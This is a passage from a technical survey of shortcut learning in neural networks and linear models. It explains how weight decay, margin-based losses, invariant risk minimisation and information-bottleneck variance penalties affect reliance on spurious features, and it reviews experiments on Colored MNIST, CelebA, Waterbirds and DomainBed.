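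The experiments show the same pattern. On Gaussian data with d = 400, and on a version of Colored MNIST with only zeros and ones, test loss was falling and C was rising as λ increased through about 0.1. C kept rising until λ was about 1 on the Gaussian data and about 10 on Colored MNIST. Bombari and Mondelli also used 10,000 images of boats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. They partly whitened the backgrounds, which evens out the variance across directions and so makes the background harder to learn. At a fixed λ of 1, C was higher when a few directions held more of the background's variance. The ordinary test loss was lower in those cases, because the background helps predict the label in data of the same kind as the training data.

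### A ridge penalty that nobody added

Without an explicit weight penalty, the linear model does not rely on the shortcut, but wide neural networks do. In Bombari and Mondelli's experiments with a two-layer network on Colored MNIST and CIFAR-10, C stayed well above zero even at λ ≈ 0.

They explain this with a random-features model, a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so that only the final weights are trained. When the number p of hidden units grows faster than n, the model's predictions match those of linear regression with a ridge penalty of

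λ̃ = (2d/n) · (μ̃²/μ₁²) + 2dλ/(μ₁²p).

The numbers μ₁² and μ̃² measure how much of the activation function is linear and how much is not. The first term remains when λ = 0 because the non-linear parts of the random features are almost unrelated between different examples. They therefore add a constant to the diagonal of the examples' similarity matrix, as a ridge penalty does.

The formula predicts that a more linear activation reduces reliance on the shortcut. With d = 400 and n = 2,000, the hidden penalty is about 0.05 for tanh and about 0.005 for a nearly linear activation. At λ = 0, C was clearly positive for tanh and close to zero for the nearly linear activation. The theorem does not cover networks that learn their first layer, but the curve for the trained network had a similar shape.

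### When the core feature is noisy

All of this assumes that the core feature, as the model receives it, contains all the information in the inputs about the label. If the core feature is noisy, least squares relies on the shortcut even without a penalty, and ridge can reduce that reliance.

The worked example shows where the effect reverses. Its core feature has noise variance v and its shortcut has within-class variance 0.19. Under squared loss with a ridge penalty, the weight on the shortcut relative to the core feature is

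b/a = 0.9(v + t)/(0.19 + t).

This ratio rises with t if v is below 0.19 and falls if v is above 0.19. In both cases it approaches 0.9, which is also the ratio after the first gradient step from zero, because the noise no longer matters under a very strong ridge. At v = 0.5, ridge lowers the ratio from 2.37 towards 0.9 and raises minority-group accuracy from 3% towards 56%.

Logistic loss has the same limit but a different starting point, 1.47v, so the reversal occurs at v ≈ 0.61. A strong ridge reduces minority accuracy from over 99% to 62% at v = 0.1, but increases it from 32% to 54% at v = 1. The output-variance penalty moved the classifier towards the Fisher discriminant, which amplified the shortcut at every noise level above zero.

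Unlike the Fisher discriminant, ridge depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose the shortcut in the noise-free case takes the values ±2 instead of ±1. It can then produce the same change in the output with half the weight, which incurs a quarter of the penalty. Its contribution to the output passes that of the core feature at t ≈ 0.29 and eventually reaches 3.6 times the core feature's. A model with penalised weights can therefore use a shortcut with large values, such as a bright colour that fills the image, while incurring little penalty.

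### The minimum-norm classifier

Gradient descent on logistic loss has a similar bias towards small weights. If some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, the loss can approach zero along many directions, and gradient descent slowly turns towards the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1. The margin is the output multiplied by the true label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. Reducing a ridge penalty towards zero leads to the same classifier.

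This preference alone does not produce shortcut learning. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) consider the two-variable animal example without label noise, which has only four distinct points: cows and camels, each on grass or sand. The max-margin classifier ignores the background no matter how rare the minority group is, because any weight on the background lowers the margin of some point. Nagarajan et al. identify two additional conditions, either of which makes a linear model use the shortcut.

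One reason a classifier relies on a shortcut is called a geometric skew. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the norm of the weights needed to separate the classes by their core features grows with the number of examples, probably because larger samples contain more hard cases. A classifier can keep its weights smaller by using the shortcut for the majority group and the core features only for the few minority examples. If the norm needed for the minority group alone is a fraction q of the norm needed for all examples, and the shortcut takes the values ±1, the shortcut's weight is at least 1 − 2√q. At q = 0.04 the weight is at least 0.6, so reversing the shortcut lowers a margin by at least 1.2, and an example with a margin of 1 is misclassified.

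The other condition, a statistical skew, has an effect when training stops early. The first gradient steps put weight on the shortcut in proportion to its correlation with the label. Later steps reduce the shortcut's relative influence only as 1/ln(time), so halving it requires squaring the training time. To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues built a dataset in which every image appeared once with an agreeing shortcut and once with a disagreeing one, then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates leave the max-margin classifier unchanged, yet neural networks trained on the skewed set relied more on the shortcut.

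Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, add noise coordinates to the four points. The core feature equals the label exactly, the shortcut takes the values ±B and agrees with the label 90% of the time, and the remaining d − 2 coordinates are random. Classifying by the core feature alone takes a weight of 1 and so a squared norm of 1. A weight of 1/B on the shortcut classifies the majority group for a squared norm of only 1/B². The k minority examples then have a margin of −1 and need a correction of 2 each. Each example's noise is a nearly unique vector of squared length about d, so the model can memorise the example for about 4/d. The total cost is roughly

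1/B² + 4k/d.

With B = 10, d = 1,000 and k = 10, this is 0.05, a twentieth of the cost of using the core feature.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if the minority group is small enough and both B and d are large enough. This can happen even with fewer weights than training examples. The constants in the proof require an impractical number of noise coordinates, well over 100,000 per minority example, but the effect appeared in an experiment with about three. With B = 10, d = 300 and 1,000 training examples, a linear model reached 100% training accuracy. On new examples, it classified about 90% of the majority group and about 30% of the minority group correctly.

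### Larger models and stronger weight decay

Sagawa and colleagues found the same memorisation on real images as in their simulation. They trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, again giving every group equal total weight in the loss. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of the worst group in the test set, while the networks wide enough to fit all the training data misclassified more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, compared with at least 42.4% for models that fitted all the training data.

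Their proof compares norms, as the 4k/d calculation does. A classifier that uses the shortcut has to memorise the minority group, so its squared norm grows with the size of that group. If the core feature is noisy, a classifier that uses it has to memorise a fixed share of the whole training set. Weighting the groups equally does not help, because the max-margin classifier depends on which examples are present, not on how much each is weighted.

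In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, weight decay prevented this only in combination with equal group weights. A penalty strong enough to stop the large models from fitting every training example substantially reduced their worst-group error under the weighted loss, but under the ordinary loss it left that error as high as before or made it worse. For models with 10,000 random features trained under the ordinary loss, no penalty strength between 10⁻⁹ and 100 gave good worst-group accuracy. The two-variable case suggests why. Once the groups have equal weight, the core feature and the shortcut are uncorrelated in the weighted data, so the ridge penalty does not favour shifting weight from one to the other. Under the ordinary loss, the correlation remains and the minority group is too small for its errors to add much to the loss.

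Puli and colleagues varied the weight penalty in their linear example with d = 800, on test data where the shortcut disagreed with the label 90% of the time. A weight decay of 10⁻⁸ raised accuracy above the unpenalised level, to about 50%. Weaker penalties made no difference, and stronger ones reduced accuracy below the unpenalised level. When the weights must stay small, a shortcut with ten times the scale of the core feature lets the model reach a lower loss than the core feature does.

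### Losses that equalise margins

Puli and colleagues propose preferring equal margins to large ones. If the core feature determines the label, a classifier based on it alone gives every example the same margin, while one that uses the shortcut gives the majority group larger margins than the minority group. They prove that in their linear example, with fewer coordinates than training examples, any classifier with equal positive margins on all training examples uses only the core feature. When margins are equal, the output is constant within each class, so this condition is the zero-noise case of a within-class variance penalty.

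They test four losses that stop rewarding a margin once it is large enough. One is spectral decoupling, the squared-output penalty from *Gradient Starvation*. Another adds λ ln(1 + f²), which grows more slowly. A third follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin and then mirrors it, so that overshooting is penalised as much as falling short. The last multiplies the output by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows.

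All four methods improved worst-group accuracy when settings were chosen by average accuracy over the classes, with no group labels used at any stage. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.5% to 70.3–76.7% on CelebA and from 69.1% to 74.5–78.7% on Waterbirds. It rose from 60.7% to 65.6–67.8% on CivilComments, a set of online comments where mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for toxicity. These experiments avoid the main weakness of the earlier Colored MNIST experiment, which was tuning on the shifted data. However, each method was run only twice, and the use of different penalty settings for each class may account for part of the gain on these unbalanced datasets.

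The same experiments contain weak evidence in favour of weight decay. On CelebA, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay. In the best run, which used a large learning rate and stopped after 13 epochs (passes through the data), the majority and minority groups had similar losses. Puli and colleagues suggest that a large learning rate and large weight decay make training too unstable for margins to grow. The evidence is weak because the comparison does not separate the effects of the two settings.

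### L1 and penalties that use prior knowledge

The L1 penalty, or lasso, penalises the sum of the absolute weights instead of the sum of their squares, and tends to set many weights to exactly zero. Whether it removes a shortcut depends on what the shortcut can replace. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) study linear models in which the modeller knows some of the core features in advance and penalises only the weights on the other inputs, which are a mixture of unidentified core features and shortcuts.

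In one of their simulations the label is 4C₁ − 0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, where the C features are known and the U features are not. When the shortcut was a combination of C₁ and C₂, every penalty removed it, because the unpenalised C features supplied the same information. When the shortcut was −0.5C₂ + U₁ + 2U₂, the L1 penalty put all the weight on it. Using U₁ and U₂ adds 1 + 2 = 3 to the L1 penalty, while using the shortcut instead, scaled to unit variance, adds only about 2.3. The L2 (ridge) penalty divided the weight about equally between the shortcut and the two core features.

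Hong and colleagues also state a proposition that L2 can never increase the weight on a shortcut. The two-variable case is a counterexample, because L2 raises the shortcut's weight from 0 to 0.31. Their proof shows that L2 shrinks the component of the weights along each independent direction of the data. But in the two-variable case, the shortcut's weight is half the difference between two of these components, and that difference can grow while both components shrink.

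Their measurements also contradict the proposition. They varied the correlation between the shortcut and an unidentified core feature, then tested on data where the shortcut was random. The entries are mean squared errors on the test data. The EYE penalty combines L1 and L2 terms to encourage reliance on the known features.

| Correlation in training | No penalty | L1 | L2 | EYE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
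| −0.04 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.57 |
| 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.02 | 2.80 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 1.32 | 4.30 |
| 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.48 | 5.89 |

L2 changes from helping to harming at a correlation between 0.06 and 0.15, while L1 works well up to 0.33. Training errors were close to zero throughout, which could not happen if the models put weight on a shortcut with much noise of its own. The shortcut must have been almost an exact combination of the other features, so the table mainly shows which of many near-perfect fits each penalty selects.

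An L1 penalty on all three weights removes a shortcut S = δ_c·C + δ_u·U with positive coefficients if and only if δ_c + δ_u ≤ 1. One unit of weight on S replaces δ_c units on C and δ_u units on U, so the shortcut reduces the total weight only if the coefficients add up to more than one. Standardising the inputs does not always make L1 safe, although Hong and colleagues argue that it does because it makes the sum equal to one. If C and U are independent, standardising makes the squares of the coefficients add up to one. The coefficients could then be 0.6 and 0.8, which add up to 1.4, so using the shortcut would reduce the L1 penalty.

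Causal effect regularisation penalises each feature in inverse proportion to its estimated effect on the label. It succeeded in every simulation, but the researchers set the effects by hand, at 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for every other feature. The simulations show that a penalty works when it targets the right feature, but they do not show that the method can find that feature.

Results on real data varied. In Colored MNIST, a suitable penalty removed most of the reliance on colour, but the known features came from a network trained on randomly coloured digits, which are not available in ordinary training. In MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another and negation words are the shortcut, penalty strengths above 0.01 reduced the shortcut's weight but also made the predictions worse. When the researchers replaced the linear model in the simulations with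 a neural network and penalised its first layer, the penalties no longer removed the shortcut, even when it was built from known features.

### Rare patterns

Weight decay helps more consistently against shortcuts that appear in only a few training images. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern, such as a small square in one corner, to a few images of one class. They then added the pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than a threshold (0.1 for datasets with ten classes). For the most visible pattern, one to three altered images among 50,000 or more were enough to raise this count significantly.

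A well-chosen weight decay lowered the count and raised accuracy on images from other classes that carried the pattern, with little loss of accuracy on clean images. Adding random noise to the inputs had a similar effect, but limiting the size of the gradients did not help without reducing accuracy. None of these methods completely removed the learned association. In a linear model, Yang and colleagues find that L2 has the same benefit when the core features have little noise and the pattern is rare but distinct, and also when the core features are noisy and the pattern is only moderately frequent and distinct.

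This agrees with how ridge treats directions of different variance. A common shortcut varies as much as the core feature, and ridge shrinks the difference between their weights most. A rare pattern is absent from nearly every image, so it has little variance. If it adds 1 to some input in 100 of 60,000 images, its variance is about 0.0017. If it is also uncorrelated with the other features, a ridge penalty of strength 0.01 keeps 14% of its weight, compared with 99% for a feature with variance 1. This protection depends on the pattern being faint as well as rare. If the pattern added 10, its variance would be 100 times as large and ridge would keep 94% of its weight.

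## Penalising the total variance of the representation

Unlike the penalties in the last section, which act on a model's weights, a penalty on the total variance of the representation acts on what the network computes. The usual argument for it comes from information theory, and Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) give the fullest version in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. They point out that L1 and L2 penalties cannot do the same job when every input, such as a pixel, mixes core and shortcut information, because a rule that uses few features then still needs many non-zero weights.

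### From the information bottleneck to variance

The information bottleneck is a principle for choosing a representation Φ(X) of an input X. The representation should keep what is relevant to the label and otherwise retain as little as possible about X. The amount it retains is the mutual information

I(X; Φ(X)) = H(Φ(X)) − H(Φ(X) | X).

H is entropy, the average number of bits needed to state a value, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The last term is the uncertainty about Φ(X) that remains once the input is known. A network without internal randomness always computes the same representation from the same input, so this term is zero. A representation that retains less information about the input then has lower entropy.

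Entropy is hard to estimate for a layer with hundreds of continuous values. Ahuja and colleagues therefore use a standard bound: among all continuous variables with variance σ², the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so

h(Φ) ≤ ½ ln(2πe σ²).

Reducing the variance lowers this ceiling on the entropy.

The second step changes what the penalty measures. Entropy depends on how many values a feature takes and how often, while variance depends on how far apart they are. A background detector that outputs ±10 instead of ±1 still carries one bit, but its variance is 100 times as large. A Gaussian feature and a two-valued feature can have equal variance but carry very different amounts of information. A result about entropy therefore needs a separate check before it applies to the variance penalty people use in practice.

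### Invariant risk minimisation and the two objectives

Ahuja and colleagues combine this penalty with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced along with Colored MNIST. IRM looks for a representation on which the same final classifier is the best possible in every training environment. Colour does not meet this condition on Colored MNIST, because the best log-odds for a classifier that sees only the colour are ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in one training environment and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the other. For the digit they are ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both, so it meets the condition.

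The exact problem is hard to solve, so most work uses an approximation called IRMv1. It multiplies the network's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and penalises the squared derivative of each environment's loss with respect to w. A non-zero derivative means the environment's loss would fall if the outputs were scaled up or down. A colour rule fitted to both environments together is too confident in the first and too cautious in the second, so it incurs this penalty.

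IRM needs environments in which the shortcut's strength differs, and it can work well when they exist. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) inserted shortcuts into three text datasets in three ways: the label generated the shortcut, a hidden common cause produced both, or the selection of examples linked them. They varied the shortcut's strength between two training environments and reversed its relation to the label in the test data. IRM beat ERM in all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut type, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. They trained only a linear classifier on a frozen language model, so the experiments do not show whether IRM changes the features a network learns.

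The combined objective sums three terms over the environments e:

Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (∂Rᵉ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² + γ Var(Φ) ]

Here Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, and Φ is the whole network up to its output. The method with all three terms is called IB-IRM. Setting λ = 0 gives IB-ERM, which is ordinary training plus a variance penalty and does not use the environments. The theory uses a stricter version that selects the predictor with the lowest entropy among all those with error below a threshold. For IB-IRM, the predictor must also be invariant.

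### When compression removes the shortcut

Ahuja and colleagues' first example has two binary features, written here as ±1. The label equals the core feature c, which takes each value with equal probability. The shortcut s equals c with probability p, which is above one half and varies by environment.

A linear classifier a·c + b·s, where c is the core feature and s is the shortcut, makes no errors as long as a exceeds the absolute value of b. Training error therefore does not distinguish a classifier that ignores the shortcut from one that gives it half the core feature's weight. IRM does not distinguish them either, even with more environments, because a classifier with no errors is already optimal in every environment.

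Entropy does distinguish them. With p = 0.9:

| Representation | Entropy | Training error |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature and shortcut | 1.47 bits | 0% |
| Core feature only | 1 bit | 0% |
| Shortcut only | 1 bit | 10% |

The core feature alone has the lowest entropy of the representations that allow zero error, so the penalty drops the shortcut. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021), a parallel proposal, relies on a general form of the same argument, that adding a feature never reduces a representation's information about the input. This explains why compression favours fewer features, but not which ones remain. In this example, the core feature remains because the shortcut alone makes errors.

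Variance leads to the same choice here, since this is the case v = 0 of the worked example.

In this example, though, the penalty prevents an unusual kind of failure. A classifier with weights 1 and 0.5 also gets the minority group right, since 1 − 0.5 is positive. It fails only when the shortcut takes a value outside the training range, such as −3. The penalty therefore protects against backgrounds more extreme than any in training, and a change in how often cows stand on sand would do no harm even without it.

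Theorem 4 in the paper extends the result to many features. For classification it assumes that:

- the label depends on which side of a plane the core features lie, apart from random flips at a rate q below one half, which is the same everywhere;
- the core features are bounded, and the plane separates them with a gap;
- every value of the core features that occurs in deployment also occurs in some training environment;
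- in training, the shortcut is a linear function of the core features plus independent, bounded noise with mean zero.

The network receives an invertible linear mixture of all the features. Under these assumptions, every solution of IB-ERM or IB-IRM has error q, the lowest possible, in every environment. ERM and IRM have no such guarantee. The third assumption matters because Ahuja and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee success if the core features can take any values at deployment. Several planes then fit the training data equally well but give different predictions elsewhere.

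The proof starts by assuming that a solution puts weight on the shortcut. The solution's output is then a function of the core features plus a multiple of the shortcut's noise. The noise pushes the output in both directions, and the classifier is right either way, so removing the noise changes no prediction. Removing it does lower the entropy, because independent noise raises entropy, so the original was not a solution. The same argument works for variance, because the variances of independent quantities add. The theorem also sets a minimum size for the weights, since a model could otherwise lower its entropy by shrinking every output.

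Theorem 5 concerns the speed of training in the two-bit example, with the exponential loss e^(−yf) and continuous-time gradient descent. For p = 0.9 and γ = 0.58, there is a time at which the ratio of the shortcut's weight to the core feature's weight has fallen to at most 0.001 under IB-ERM but is still at least 0.09 under ERM.

Solving the equations from zero initial weights shows that ERM's shortcut weight rises towards ½ ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 1.10 and stays there. The ratio of shortcut to core weight falls only because the core weight keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of time, so the ratio would take more than 10³⁰⁰ units of time to reach 0.001. With the penalty, the shortcut weight itself goes to zero, and the core weight settles at the solution of a·eᵃ = 1/(2γ), about 0.52. Outputs this small leave every example, including those in the minority group, with a substantial gradient.

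### When compression removes the core feature

A second example from the same paper reverses the result. The label is the exclusive-or of two core bits, flipped with probability q. The shortcut is a copy of the label, flipped at a rate that varies by environment but stays below q. Neither core bit predicts the label alone, so a representation based on them needs two bits, while one based on the shortcut needs only one. The shortcut is also more accurate in training, so both the loss and the entropy penalty favour it.

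In that case ERM would have used the shortcut anyway, but with different numbers the bottleneck amplifies reliance on it. If the label noise is 5% and the shortcut's error rate is 10%, the core rule is more likely to be right when the two disagree, so the best classifier for the training data follows the core rule and errs 5% of the time. A bottleneck that allows 10% error would still use the shortcut, because it needs one bit less information.

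Whether the core feature takes two bits depends on which layer is penalised. A network can compute the exclusive-or in an early layer and pass on only the one-bit result. A penalty on a later layer would then affect the core rule and the shortcut equally, and the choice between them would depend on accuracy. The penalty is most harmful when it acts on a layer that still represents the parts of the core feature separately.

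Ahuja and colleagues explain the two outcomes by distinguishing between fully and partially informative core features. Core features are fully informative if, once they are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. They are partially informative if the shortcut adds some.

Label noise makes a core feature partially informative only if the shortcut follows the noisy label rather than the core feature. In Colored MNIST the colour follows the noisy label, so it carries information that the digit lacks. When the digit indicates 1 and the colour indicates 0, the label is 1 with a probability of only about 0.35 in the pooled training data. If the colour followed the digit instead, the probability would be 0.75 whatever the colour.

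Ahuja and colleagues argue that most datasets labelled by people should have fully informative core features, because annotators look at the object. They make an exception for blurred objects, where an annotator may use the background instead.

However, this argument is about the image, while a penalty acts on features as the network measures them. If the network measures an animal's shape poorly, its core feature is only partially informative, even if the annotator saw the animal clearly. This is true in the worked example whenever core noise is above zero, and in those cases the penalty raised the shortcut's relative weight.

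IRM can help when core features are partially informative. The second half of Theorem 4 covers a regression setting in which the label is a linear function of the core features plus noise, and the shortcut is correlated with that noise in at least one training environment. In this setting, IRM and IB-IRM recover the core features, while ERM and IB-ERM fail. The theorem requires more than twice as many environments as input dimensions, and no image dataset has close to that many.

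Both penalties can also be needed at once. Suppose that one shortcut is a noisy copy of the core feature and another is a noisy copy of the label. IRM excludes the copy of the label, because its relation to the label varies between environments. IRM permits the copy of the core feature, which adds no information about the label beyond the core feature itself and so does not change the best classifier. The entropy penalty removes this remaining shortcut. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend IB-IRM when nobody knows which kind of core feature a dataset has.

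### The experiments of 2021

Ahuja and colleagues tested three image datasets that they class as fully informative. The entries are test accuracies in percent.

| Dataset | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour-shifted MNIST | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Terra Incognita | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| COCO with coloured backgrounds | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

In the MNIST variant, each of the ten digits has its own colour. The colour always matches the digit in one training environment, matches it at least 90% of the time in the other, and is random at test time. The variance penalty closed about 30% of the gap to a model trained on images without this correlation, which reached 99.0%. The researchers chose the penalty strength using data from the training environments, and choosing it on test data gave nearly the same result. On the original Colored MNIST, however,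 where the digit is only partially informative, the result depends heavily on how the penalty is tuned.

They applied this penalty to the last hidden layer and used no weight decay, so training could lower the penalty without changing the network's predictions, by shrinking that layer's activations and enlarging the output weights to match, as in the earlier example with a single hidden unit. The gain on colour-shifted MNIST therefore probably comes from the path that training took in its 2,000 steps rather than from a different optimum.

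The evidence from the other two datasets is more limited. The Terra Incognita result, on camera-trap images, covers one test location and three runs, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points for ERM. IRM alone gained almost five points there, which the theory does not predict for fully informative features. On COCO, a dataset of everyday objects, the test backgrounds had colours that never appeared in training. The researchers did not tune the penalty, and the model was still wrong on more than two thirds of the images with it.

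They also used a set of linear test problems. The entries for Example 1, a regression problem, are mean squared errors, and those for the other problems are the fraction of test examples misclassified.

| Problem | Core features | Environments | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Partially informative | 3 | 13.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 | 11.7 |
| Example 2 | Fully informative | 3 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
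| Example 2 | Fully informative | 6 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Example 3 | Partially informative | 3 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Example 3 | Partially informative | 6 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

IB-ERM did best where the theory predicts it should. IB-IRM was less reliable. It failed on Example 2 with six environments, although Theorem 4 covers that problem, so the cause must have been either the approximate IRM penalty or its tuning.

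### What Example 2 tests

Example 2 is a version of the cow and camel problem in which the two features differ greatly in scale. The five core coordinates are centred on ±0.01 and the five background coordinates on ±1, with noise proportional to those values. The background matches the animal in 95% to 99% of training examples, depending on the environment.

A model needs weights 100 times as large to get the same output from the core feature as from the background, which makes the problem hard for ordinary training. The variance penalty applies to the output of a linear model, where large weights can undo this difference in scale, so the core feature gains no advantage from having a raw variance thousands of times smaller. The result depends instead on the noise in each feature relative to its size. When the coordinates are averaged and both features are rescaled to ±1, the core feature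 has a within-class variance of 0.02 and the background about 0.14, mostly from the mismatched examples. The Fisher formula then gives the background about one seventh of the core feature's influence, which is too little to cause errors.

A later variant of the problem provides a check on this explanation. In *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Deng and Jia (2022) made the background always match the animal in training. Both features then have the same relative noise and differ only in scale, so the Fisher formula gives them equal influence. If test backgrounds are random, the background conflicts with the animal in half the examples, and a classifier that gives both features equal influence gets about half of those wrong, for an error of about 25%. IB-ERM's measured error was 22% to 23%, compared with 45% to 50% for ERM. After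 a random rotation mixed the coordinates, IB-ERM's error was higher, between 35% and 46%.

So the penalty compensated for the difference in scale but did not identify the core feature. The error was zero in the original Example 2 because mismatches made the background the noisier feature.

### A shortcut simpler than the core feature

Theorem 4 assumes that the shortcut is a noisy version of the core feature. In Deng and Jia's first counterexample, the core feature is instead a noisy version of the shortcut. The shortcut is always −2 in one training environment and +2 in the other, and the core feature equals the shortcut plus or minus 1. The label is the sign of the core feature, so the shortcut predicts the label perfectly in training. The shortcut is also constant within each environment and therefore has zero entropy there, so IB-IRM selects it. In the test environment the shortcut is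 always 1 and the core feature is −1 or 3, and the selected rule is wrong half the time.

In their second counterexample, the label generates the shortcut, which is ±1 in one environment and ±0.5 in the other. The core feature takes six values, from −4 to −2 and from 2 to 4. It has 2.6 bits of entropy and the shortcut has one bit in each environment, so the entropy criterion selects the shortcut. The shortcut's sign is reversed in the test data, so the error is 100%.

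Replacing entropy with variance makes this second result less severe. Relative to its size, the core feature varies slightly less within each class than the shortcut does over the two environments. By the Fisher formula, a classifier trained with a strong variance penalty would use both features and misclassify one third of the test examples. This is still a failure, because a classifier using only the core feature would make no errors.

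Deng and Jia then prove a general version. If the shortcut separates the two labels perfectly across all training environments and has less entropy than the core feature in each, then IB-ERM and IB-IRM fail, as do ERM and IRM. Perfect separation leaves no minority group in which the shortcut predicts the wrong label. This can easily happen in a space of many dimensions, where a plane can usually separate a small number of points however they are labelled. They estimate that separation is likely when the number of environments is less than half the number of shortcut dimensions.

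Their remedy, counterfactual supervision, uses information from outside the training data. The method first runs IB-ERM and finds which directions of the input the resulting representation uses. It then makes two copies of one training example, changing only the values along those directions, to large negative values in one copy and large positive values in the other. A person labels both copies. If the labels are the same, the representation has been using a shortcut, so the method deletes those directions and runs IB-ERM again. If the labels differ, the method keeps the representation.

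Under the linear model, this provably finds the core features, even with a single training environment. It also requires that every classifier on the core features that is optimal in training be optimal in deployment, which is a weaker condition than overlap. The practical difficulty is that pushing an image far along an arbitrary direction in pixel space may produce something nobody can label.

Deng and Jia's third synthetic problem is a clear case of amplification. Its core feature has large values and high entropy, while its shortcut has small values and low entropy. ERM misclassified 16% of test examples with one training environment and 18% with six, while IB-ERM misclassified 50% in both cases. ERM did fairly well because the core feature's large values made it easy to use, and IB-ERM's penalty removed that advantage. The counterfactual method's error was 11% with one environment and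 1% with six. Deng and Jia attribute its remaining errors to the use of variance in place of entropy.

On a Colored MNIST with the usual label noise, IB-ERM and ERM both scored 9.9%, which means both relied on the colour. IB-IRM reached 43.8% and the counterfactual method 60.0%.

### Tests on larger benchmarks

Later tests mostly use DomainBed, a collection of datasets in which a model is trained on several kinds of image and tested on a new kind. These tests measure generalisation to a new domain, and none records which shortcut a model uses.

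*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) compares the calibration of IB-IRM with that of ERM and four other versions of IRM. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On rotated digits and on VLCS, a set of photographs from four sources, IB-IRM's calibration error varied least across environments. On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it varied slightly more than ERM's. IB-IRM's average accuracy was 76.8% and ERM's 77.4%, but the researchers had stopped training early to make the accuracies similar, so these figures are weak evidence of how the methods differ in accuracy. One would expect a penalty that shrinks outputs to improve calibration, and a model can become less confident without changing any of its decisions.

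In *Towards Modality Generalization*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2024) include IB-ERM among ten methods for generalising to new domains. Their benchmark tests models on a type of data absent from training, such as sound after training on video and text. They conclude that existing methods have trouble with such data.

The most direct evidence on penalty strength is negative. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo et al., 2025) reports an average accuracy over five DomainBed datasets of 62.6% for IB-IRM and 63.3% for ERM, but its individual ERM scores average 62.5%, so the two methods are about level. On Terra Incognita, IB-IRM scored 43.4% and ERM 46.1%, so the improvement that Ahuja and colleagues saw at one location did not recur. On DomainNet, the largest of the five, IB-IRM was almost six points behind ERM, although IRM without the bottleneck was further behind.

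Vuong and colleagues also varied the strength of the bottleneck on PACS, holding out each style in turn:

| Style held out | Accuracy (%) at strength 1 | At strength 10 | At strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 97.7 | 97.2 | 97.5 |
| Paintings | 89.8 | 87.9 | 85.6 |
| Cartoons | 82.4 | 82.2 | 75.9 |
| Sketches | 82.6 | 78.5 | 44.1 |
| Mean of the four | 88.1 | 86.5 | 75.8 |

Accuracy on photographs hardly changed, while accuracy on sketches fell by almost half. Vuong and colleagues explain this with a corollary, which states that the least informative of the representations that are optimal on the training domains discards part of the core information, unless the training domains are diverse enough or some other condition already guarantees generalisation. Photographs, paintings and cartoons all have colour and texture, which may be enough to classify them. A network under strong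 pressure to compress can then discard much of the information about shape, and sketches contain little else.

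## Penalising variation among images of the same object or across environments

A penalty on total variance suppresses the features that add most to the penalty, which may include the core feature. A variance penalty can work better if the training data identify images of the same object. If two photographs show the same cow, the differences between them are irrelevant to whether it is a cow. *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) turns this idea into a regulariser called CoRe.

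### The conditional variance penalty

CoRe needs an identifier for some of the training images, such as the name of the person shown. Images with the same label and the same identifier form a group. With m groups, nⱼ images in group j and an average output f̄ⱼ in that group, training minimises

average loss + λ · (1/m) Σⱼ (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f̄ⱼ)²

where the inner sum runs over the images in group j. An image without an identifier forms a group of its own and adds nothing to the penalty. In classification, f is the output before its conversion to a probability. Other versions penalise the standard deviation instead of the variance, or the loss instead of the output. On one small dataset all four versions had test errors between 15.1% and 15.6%, compared with 18.1% without the penalty.

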